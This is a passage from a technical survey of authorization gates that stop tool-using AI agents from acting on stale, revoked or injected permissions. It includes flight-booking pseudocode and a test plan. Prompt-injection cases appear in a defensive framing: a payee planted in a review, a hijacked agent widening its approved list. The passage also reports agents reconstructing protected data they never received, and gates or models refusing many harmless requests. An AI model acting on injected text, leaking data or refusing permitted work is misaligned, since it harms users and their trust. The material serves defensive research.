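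When the service also checked the permission, it published none of the 12, as its design guarantees. In 11 of the 12 runs, the agents then published to a staging site, for which they had separate approval, and in the other they stopped. The release instructions had named staging as the fallback, so the agents didn't have to invent a safe alternative. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step.

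The service experiment also measured recovery after a refusal, which keeps the action safe but can leave the user's task unfinished. In 42 runs per model, the agent could still finish the task properly, for example by obtaining a new version of a record. GPT-5.6 Sol finished properly in 30 of those runs and Sonnet 5.5 in 16.

A model left to decide whether to proceed can commit actions it should abort, or abort harmless ones. In an artificial test, Santos-Grueiro showed models a warning that a record was no longer valid and asked them to commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 flagged actions. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only four, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones because it would not commit without rechecking facts, which the test did not allow.

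### When the target changes but the approval doesn't

An approval can become out of date even if nobody withdraws it, because its target can change before the action takes effect. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, produced this failure in a coding system with several sessions. One session asked to write to a file and waited for approval. Meanwhile, another session got its own approval and saved a newer version. When the first session's approval came through, its user, path, operation and permission all passed the system's checks, and the system overwrote the newer version.

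This failure happened in the only live run that reached that point, so the result shows that it is possible but not how common it is. The system refused cancelled and rejected requests, but it never compared the file's current revision with the one the request was based on.

The researchers then tied each approval to a revision. In 300 scripted cases, this blocked all 160 conflicting writes and allowed all 140 valid ones. Like CommitGate's zeros, the result mainly confirms that the code applies its rule. The researchers' more useful point is that a timeout can't replace comparing revisions, because no single timeout avoids both kinds of error. A short timeout rejects an approval that someone took an hour to consider, even if nothing has changed, while a long one accepts an approval despite an edit made seconds ago.

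Permission can also be revoked and later restored. Suppose the user stops all payments on Tuesday and allows them again on Wednesday for a different purchase. A payment queued on Monday would then go through under the new permission. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Effect*, prevent this with a generation number that changes whenever someone revokes and restores a permission. Without that number, their system allowed six unsafe actions in 120 test cases.

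The researchers also changed permissions while real calls were in progress. All 12 relevant changes stopped the action, and none of the 12 unrelated changes did. Several competing designs passed the same tests after the researchers added the missing checks, so the choice of design matters less than whether the list of checks is complete.

### When the user changes part of the instruction

Users revise requests more often than they cancel them. Suppose a user is booking flights for two passengers, A and B, then moves B to Saturday. An assistant that keeps every old approval could put B on the wrong flight, while one that discards them all would force the user to confirm A's unchanged booking again.

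Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, keep a graph of what each permission depends on. Its nodes hold the user's decisions, facts from trusted sources such as the current fare, and values derived from both. When something changes, the system invalidates only the set

I = Δ ∪ Reach(Δ)

where Δ contains the nodes that changed directly and Reach(Δ) contains everything that depends on them. B's new date invalidates the flight chosen for B but leaves A's booking untouched.

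The graph records separately whether a value is current and whether the user has authorised it. A new quote of $120 is current, but the user hasn't authorised it if their limit is $100. Some consequences also need separate approval. If the user pays a $348 fare with a non-refundable $500 certificate, approving the booking doesn't mean approving the loss of the remaining $152.

When information is missing, the system asks only for what it can't work out from other answers. If a missing fare would also supply the total and the payment amount, it fetches only the fare. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a trade-off in which too many requests for renewed permission lead users to grant broad standing approvals, while too few leave stale permissions in force.

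On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, agents across three models took an unsafe action in 75 of 492 runs without the graph and in eight with it. With the graph, task success rose or stayed the same in five of the six combinations of model and domain. The customers were simulated. Two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol judged which actions were unsafe, and a person settled disagreements.

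In a second set of cases, Wang and colleagues allowed each method at most four requests for missing information or approval. Reusing old approvals without checking them led to unsafe actions in 702 cases. Discarding every approval led to no unsafe actions, but only 25% of cases ended safely with the right result, compared with 91.7% for the graph. The researchers built these cases to contain the changes their system handles, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

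The main drawback is that a developer must write down every dependency by hand. If the rules don't record that a flight depends on its date, changing the date will leave the old flight approved.

### Reusing a check without reusing the permission

Some checks take enough time or computation that developers want to save their results. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) separates the analysis of what an action would do from the permission to do it. Code can sometimes reuse the analysis, but it must check the permission each time. In the paper's example, a support agent prepares a $73 refund and a notification to the company's helpdesk.

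| What changes afterwards | Is the old analysis still good? | Is the refund still allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| The colour theme of a dashboard | Yes | Yes, if the current permission and budget checks pass |
| The refund becomes $50 | No | Possibly, after a new analysis |
| The company's limit drops to $40 | Yes | No |
| The notification now goes to an outside address | No | No |

In the third row, the old analysis is still correct, but the action is now forbidden. A system that cached the decision instead of the analysis would pay the refund.

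Reusing analyses cut the total cost by only 3.49% in the JavaScript version and 1.79% in the Python one, so a developer with a simple assistant would do better to rerun every check. The original prototype also lacked Li and colleagues' generation numbers, so restoring a revoked permission could revive an old request.

### Verdicts that expire

Google's User Alignment Critic and Anthropic's automatic reviewer both use a model to approve actions, and a model's approval can also go out of date. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured this in five simulated control systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. It retested approvals that were correct when issued eight simulator steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% had become wrong, depending on the system, with no attacker involved.

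Their remedy estimates how long each approval will last:

lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent average rate of change

with a fixed maximum. At a fare of $500 and a limit of $600, the distance is $100. If the fare has recently moved by about $4 a minute, the approval lasts 25 minutes. With this rule, the share of expired approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%. In the one system where the researchers measured the side effects, the rule cost nothing in performance, whereas a fixed deadline for every approval made performance noticeably worse.

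The estimate assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past, so it fails when a fare jumps from $500 to $700 in one step. The test also used approvals from a rule-based checker, not from a language model. The method suits decisions that an assistant can easily correct, such as which fares to keep watching. For a payment, the sink should check the actual price.

Shraga and colleagues also propose that every approval include a record of what was checked and when, a rule for when the approval expires, and a safe action to take if it does. The safe action is easy to neglect. Doing nothing is usually safe if approval expires before the assistant buys a ticket, but not if the assistant has already cancelled the user's old flight and is about to book the replacement.

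### Refused work and outages

Checks at the commit block some actions that would have been harmless. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record, each holding a permit for its current version, one succeeded and fifteen failed, because the first write created a new version. Making the permits last longer made no difference. If an airline gave each flight a single version number, one assistant's booking could block another's for a different seat.

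An agent can even block its own approved actions. In a LangChain test, all five models sent two approved changes to the same ticket in one message. The first change raised the version number, which invalidated the approval for the second. Conditions that check only the relevant facts, like those Zheng and colleagues tested, prevent many of these refusals.

The authorisation service can also fail, and a system that requires proof of current permission must then either stop or fall back on an old approval. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested agents recovering from errors, when they may retry steps under permissions obtained earlier. In 112 scripted operations, the permission had expired, changed or been revoked, or the authorisation service was unavailable. A system that checked permission only at the start allowed all 112, while one that rechecked before each sensitive operation refused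 them all. The second system still completed all 16 recoveries in which the permission remained valid.

An agent is right to refuse a $500 payment during an outage of the approval service, but this policy lets anyone who can take the service offline stop every agent that depends on it. For low-risk actions, such as adding a label to a support ticket, a developer might reasonably accept an approval that is a few minutes old.

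### Requests already on their way

Many services don't offer an atomic check. Matoi's test on GitHub could recheck permission only on its own side, immediately before sending each request, and revoking permission after that couldn't recall the request. Zhou and Zhang note more generally that what revocation can prevent depends on how far the operation has progressed. For example, it can stop an email that is waiting to be sent, but it can't undo the disclosure once the email has arrived.

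Stopping the assistant may not stop its work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with another company. The user cancels the task, the software revokes its token and the program exits. Each step succeeds, but a remote worker then picks up the message and completes the reservation.

In one paper's tests, neither cancelling the task nor revoking the permission centrally stopped an action that was already scheduled. The action stopped only when the service that would carry it out had also installed a fence, a rule to reject anything that relied on the old permission. The paper's system reports whether the action was stopped, not stopped or unknown. If a service offers no way to query an operation, fence it off or let it expire, the accurate result is "unknown".

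A lost reply leaves the same uncertainty. If the airline's confirmation never arrives, the ticket may or may not exist, and trying again could buy a second one. Li and colleagues' system looks up the original request by a unique key. If the booking exists, the system returns the receipt. If it definitely doesn't, the system checks the user's permission again before retrying, because the user may have changed their mind. If the lookup is inconclusive, the system waits. In their tests, removing the lookup caused no unsafe actions but left six tasks unfinished that could have been completed.

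Most airlines are unlikely to check a customer's permission with an outside service when they issue a ticket. The closest substitute many users can get is a single-use payment card with a spending limit. The card expires, and the user can cancel it before the airline charges it. It doesn't restrict which flight the assistant books, so code still has to check the flight before sending the booking. If the user's message withdrawing permission arrives after the charge, the assistant can't simply undo the purchase. Cancelling the ticket is a new action that may carry a fee, and the user has to approve it separately.

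## A complete threat model and an executable check for one assistant

The threat model below covers a single task, booking flight A to Lisbon on 12 March for at most $600. The assistant runs in a browser profile that is signed in only to the airline, so it can't reach the user's mailbox.

| Part | For the flight booking |
|---|---|
| What needs protection | The money on the card, the airline account, the passport number, and a seat on the right plane |
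| Adversaries | Anyone who can post a review, and the advertiser on the page. They know how the gate works but can't change the user's request, the browser or the airline's servers |
| Harm without an adversary | The fare changes, the user cancels, or the model makes a mistake |
| Trusted | The airline, the browser, the gate's code and the card issuer |
| Untrusted | The model and everything it writes |
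| Failure | The airline makes a booking or a charge that the user's request doesn't permit at that moment |
| Not covered | A dishonest airline, malware, hostile browser extensions, and a poor choice among bookings the user would permit |

### The gate

The gate takes four main inputs. The authority envelope states which values each argument is allowed to have and who is allowed to have written them. An observation record holds a value, its possible writers, the time the browser read it and its version. The proposed call names a tool and points to one record for each argument. The grant permits one booking under this envelope until the grant expires or the user withdraws it.

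The envelope for this task contains one tool, `book`, with four arguments.

| Argument | Accepted value | Permitted writers | Must still be current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Flight A, 12 March, one seat, no extras, total above $0 and at most $600 | Airline | Yes, and at most five minutes old |
| Passenger | The user's name and passport number | User | No |
| Payee | Any | Airline | No |
| Card | The saved card | User | No |

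The user doesn't know the airline's merchant account number, so the envelope accepts any payee that the airline supplied. The flight, date and fare form a single record because, if they were checked separately, the model could pair one flight with the fare of a cheaper one and each value would still pass.

```
def gate(call, envelope, records, grant, sink):
    try:
        rules = envelope.tools.get(call.tool)
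        if rules is None:
            return refuse("tool not in envelope")
        if call.args.keys() != rules.keys():
            return refuse("missing or extra argument")
        used = {name: records[call.args[name]] for name in rules}
        for name, rule in rules.items():
            rec = used[name]
            if not rule.accepts(rec.value):
                return refuse(name + " outside envelope")
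            if not rec.writers or not rec.writers <= rule.writers:
                return refuse(name + " from a forbidden writer")
        with sink.lock():            # all of this happens, or none of it
            for name, rule in rules.items():
                rec = used[name]
                if rule.deciding:
                    if not 0 <= now() - rec.time_read <= rule.max_age:
                        return refuse(name + " read too long ago")
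                    if sink.version_of(rec) != rec.version:
                        return refuse(name + " has changed")
            if not grant.live_for(envelope.id):
                return refuse("permission withdrawn, expired or used")
            grant.consume()
            return sink.write(call.tool, used)
    except Exception:
        return refuse("check could not finish")
```

This pseudocode illustrates the logic and is not a tested product. The model supplies only record identifiers, and trusted code fills in the values. If the model invents a value, the lookup fails and the gate blocks the action.

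The writer check tests whether every possible writer of a value is on the permitted list. It also has to reject an empty list of writers, because the empty set is a subset of every set and an unlabelled value would otherwise pass.

The last two checks and the booking run as one indivisible operation, as in CommitGate, so the user can't cancel between the checks and the write. If the booking fails, the grant stays unused. A price rise from $500 to $505 would also cause a refusal, even though the user would accept the new price. After such a refusal, ordinary code can reread the offer and resubmit the call without waiting for the model.

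### Six cases

| Case | What the gate receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest booking | A current $500 offer and a live grant | Books |
| Payee planted in a review | A payee record that a customer wrote | Refuses: payee from a forbidden writer |
| Price moves from $500 to $700 | A $500 offer whose version is out of date | Refuses: offer has changed |
| User cancels during planning | A withdrawn grant | Refuses: permission withdrawn |
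| Right airline, wrong date | A genuine, current offer for 13 March | Refuses: offer outside envelope |
| Harmless page update | A new advertisement and an unchanged offer | Books |

Tracing the cases again with one check missing shows what each check contributes.

| Change to the gate | Effect on the six cases |
|---|---|
| Remove the known-tool check | None |
| Remove the accepted-value check | The wrong date gets through |
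| Remove the writer check | The planted payee gets through |
| Remove the version check | The price rise gets through, and the airline charges $700 |
| Remove the grant check | The cancelled booking gets through |
| Make the last line book instead of refuse | None |
| Compare the version of the whole page | The harmless update causes a refusal |
| Refuse every call | The honest booking and the harmless update both fail |

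Two changes make no difference in these cases, so a developer who tested only these cases wouldn't notice if the parts they alter were broken. A call to a tool for buying gift vouchers would exercise the known-tool check, though even without that check, the missing rules would cause an error and the last line would refuse the call. To test the last line, the developer can make the airline's version lookup time out.

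A reviewer can still influence which record the model picks. If the airline sells both a $590 refundable ticket and a $500 non-refundable ticket for flight A, both offers fit the envelope, and a review could steer the model to either. To prevent this, the user would have to specify the ticket type in the request or choose it at the approval prompt.

### Policy languages and runtime harnesses

A developer can write some of these checks in an existing policy language. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, has rules that permit or forbid requests. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, a rule specifies who is acting, the action and the resource, and can add conditions. Cedar refuses a request unless at least one rule permits it, according to *RAISE* (2026). A rule for the flight might look like this:

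```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"flight-assistant",
  action == Action::"book",
  resource == Flight::"A"
) when {
  context.date == "12 March" &&
  context.totalCents > 0 && context.totalCents <= 60000 &&
  context.payeeWriter == "airline"
};
```

The application supplies the facts in `context`, so the condition on the payee works only if other code has tracked who wrote it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example policy in Rego, the language used by the general-purpose policy engine Open Policy Agent. The policy refuses by default and permits a tool only if the user's delegation lists it and hasn't expired. When an instruction comes from retrieved content, the policy permits nothing irreversible and requires a person to review even a read. An assistant on the airline's site would therefore have to wait for review before following an instruction on the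 page, even one to open the fare rules.

Some rules depend on earlier events. *Tether* (2026) compares policies for an agent that must not upload a file of server data. The Cedar policy lists the one file the agent may upload. A policy written in a language called Dogwood can instead forbid the agent from uploading any copy of the server file, unless the agent has since rewritten that copy. The flight gate has to check only one fact about the past, whether the assistant has already used its permission to book, which the grant records.

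A policy engine usually only returns a decision. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system in which a policy decision point returns "allow", "deny" or "require approval", and a separate enforcement point queries it before running the tool. The sink still has to perform the final check as it makes the booking.

**Progent** was designed for agents. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe rules that allow or forbid a tool according to its arguments. Forbid rules take effect first, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the system applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

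A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that decides logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any other change needs approval, as only 6% of updates did on AgentDojo.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5% with the first policy alone, and to 1.0% when it accepted every proposed update. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the policies. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model.

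Automatic narrowing can still cause harm. If the policy allows any Lisbon flight under $600, a review could lead the model to narrow the policy to the worst of those flights, and the solver would accept the change. Progent also doesn't cover clicks on a screen, so an assistant that operates the airline's page would need its clicks translated into named actions first.

Mellafe Zuvic, whose ScopeGate checks a similar list of conditions, would not let a model write any part of the policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses one model to turn instructions into Cedar rules and another to judge whether the rules match the intent. For one flight, the user can fill in a fixed form with fields for the destination, date and limit, so no model needs to write the policy.

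Organisations may also want limits that apply to every task. Suppose a company caps all bookings at $2,000. In Progent, the company has to write the cap as a rule forbidding larger payments. If it instead wrote a rule allowing payments up to $2,000, Progent would apply that rule and never check the user's $600 limit. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, avoid this problem with two tiers of Cedar policy. The owner of the data sets the maximum, and the agent's own policy can only tighten it.

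A gate also needs a program around it to pause calls, ask the user and keep records. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime harness that separates the actions a model proposes from those the host application authorises. It has permission modes, confirmation steps and a log that developers can replay after a failure. Jin and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee. A harness like this gives the gate one place to run, but someone still has to write the rules for the flight.

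### Where each check can run

| Check | Browser | Proxy | Tool server | Airline's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and arguments | Reads the form and the outgoing request | Reads the request, if it can decrypt it | Reads the call | Reads the request and its own record of the offer |
| Writers | Can label each part of the page | Needs labels from the browser | Can label only the data it returns | Can separate its own text from customers' text |
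| Current values | Just before sending | Just before sending | Just before sending | With the booking |
| Grant | Just before sending | Just before sending | Just before sending | With the booking, if it receives the grant |

A proxy here is a program that the assistant's requests pass through on their way to the website. A tool server is a program that offers tools such as `book`. If the airline runs the tool server itself, it can run every check as part of the booking.

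Mellafe Zuvic describes three places to put ScopeGate: inside the assistant's application, in a proxy on the same machine, or in a gateway shared by many agents. All three give the same protection if every call with side effects passes through the gate. Progent's proxy requires no change to the agent's code, but it does not cover tools built into the agent. Its library version covers those tools and takes a few lines of code.

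*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) and *Sovereign Execution Broker* both keep credentials away from the agent so that it can't bypass the gate. But a browser attaches the airline's cookies automatically, so a browser-based gate has to stop a bad request before the browser sends it.

Most airlines won't accept an envelope or a grant from a customer's assistant. The developer can still do the following:

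1. Map the airline's booking form by hand, recording which fields hold the flight, date, total and payee, and which parts of the page customers write.
2. Reread the offer and check the grant just before paying.
3. Compare the outgoing request with the envelope, and block it if a field is missing or unfamiliar.
4. Pay with a single-use card capped at $600.
5. Compare the airline's confirmation with the envelope, and alert the user to any difference.

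Jiang and colleagues suggest using a model to judge whether an action had the intended result, but warn that its judgements can vary and each takes time. Ordinary code can check a flight number, a date and a total.

These measures leave a short gap between the last check and the booking. The card prevents a charge above $600, but the airline could still change the flight time or ticket conditions during that gap, and the user's cancellation could arrive too late. If a reply is lost, a gate outside the airline's service must also report the result as unknown. The last line of the pseudocode would wrongly report it as a refusal. If the airline redesigned its form, the gate would refuse every booking until someone updated the map.

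### A test plan

| Type of task | Examples | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A review supplies a payee or says that the booking requires a voucher | No booking or payment |
| Authorised | The right flight at $500, and again at exactly $600 | One booking |
| Near-miss | 13 March, two seats, $600.01, or 600 in another currency | No booking |
| Benign | Summarise the fare rules | A summary and no booking request |
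| Harmless change | The advertisement changes or someone posts a review | One booking |
| Timed change | The fare rises or the user cancels during planning, or between the first checks and the lock | No booking |
| Late cancellation | The user cancels after the booking | The booking stands, and the user learns that the cancellation came too late |

The tester should trigger the timed changes deliberately, because a random change will rarely fall between the first checks and the lock. Running every attack without the gate also helps. If the model never attempts an attack even then, zero successful attacks with the gate is not evidence that the gate works.

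The test run should continue after a refusal, since agents often try again. At the strictest level of *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payment authorisation, models made 9,385 transfer calls in 4,960 evaluations, and the policy refused them all. The test should record whether any retry gets through and whether the assistant finds a permitted way to finish. A clear explanation of the refusal helps it find one, but Ali and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent could use the explanation to get a forbidden recipient added to the approved list, so nothing the agent can write should change the envelope.

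The tester should count requests sent separately from effects completed, using the airline's records, not the assistant's account. The first count measures how easily text misleads the model, and the second measures whether the gate stops it. Santos-Grueiro also separates authorised completions, unauthorised effects, safe failures to finish, refusals for missing evidence, and test equipment failures, so a crashed browser doesn't count as a successful defence.

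Even if an attack succeeds in none of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still extends to about 31%. Bringing the upper limit below 1% takes about 370 runs without a successful attack. For the gate's own code, testing new near-misses is more useful than repeating the same calls.

A gate that refuses everything passes every attack and near-miss test. Hossen points out that, without authorised and near-miss tasks, such a gate would score the same as one that distinguishes good requests from bad ones. In a test with 90 attacks and 10 authorised bookings, it would be right 90% of the time but useless to customers, because it would refuse every booking.

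A fairer score treats the two groups separately. Let a be the share of forbidden requests the gate stops and u the share of permitted requests it lets through. The score is

a + u − 1

A perfect gate scores 1. A gate that refuses everything has a = 1 and u = 0, so it scores 0. A gate that allows everything also scores 0.

### How much useful work gates lose

Ali and colleagues' results show the trade-off. One of their policies combined fixed rules with a risk score from 0 to 100 and refused any request that scored above a threshold. They tested it on 1,093 synthetic attacks and 555 permitted requests. The last column applies the formula to their figures.

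| Risk threshold | Attacks stopped | Permitted requests refused | a + u − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.91% | 89.91% | 0.10 |
| 50 | 91.67% | 37.66% | 0.54 |
| 75 | 74.57% | 4.68% | 0.70 |
| 90 | 73.65% | 3.60% | 0.70 |

The strictest setting stops nearly every attack but would make the product unusable by refusing too many legitimate requests. The formula weights missed attacks and wrongful refusals equally, although a stolen payment usually harms a user more than a refused booking. A developer should therefore report both error rates and choose the balance between them separately for each tool.

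Exact rules did better than a risk score in the same study. On AgentDojo, the researchers required each recipient or destination to appear in the user's request or an existing directory, and required high-risk actions to match a word in the request. The rules left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected and blocked 523 of the 588 attacks that could be scored. The tests replayed fixed calls, so they don't show how a live agent would respond to a refusal.

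The rules did worst on travel, where they blocked only 79 of 120 attacks. Attackers asked for a calendar entry or a hotel review, neither of which has a suspicious recipient. The flight gate would refuse both because its envelope contains no tool for either. Five of the six ordinary tasks that the rules broke involved inviting someone whose email address was on a web page. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) found a similar problem in its own system. Of 22 runs with false alarms, 15 involved information in free text, mostly recipients the user had authorised in a form that the system's approved list didn't use.

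Millstone and colleagues, who work for the data company Redpanda, measured the loss with live agents on simulated business software. Their gate cut the share of runs with a forbidden disclosure or action from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of runs that fulfilled the request also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but many of the successes without the gate had exposed protected data. The share of runs that were both useful and safe rose by 21.8 percentage points. The gate didn't stop every leak. In four final answers, the agent reconstructed a protected value that it had never received.

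A gate can also catch ordinary mistakes. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a system called FORGE denied 93 calls across 68 of 600 simulated airline trials. Of those calls, 42 broke the cancellation rules and 22 would have added bags the customer hadn't requested. Refusing an unrequested bag loses no useful work if the agent then completes the booking without it.

The flight gate should reject few good bookings when the task is this specific, because the user has already chosen almost every value. For a vaguer request, such as "somewhere warm in March", the assistant can search and compare fares without permission to pay. Once the user chooses a flight, trusted code can create the envelope from it.
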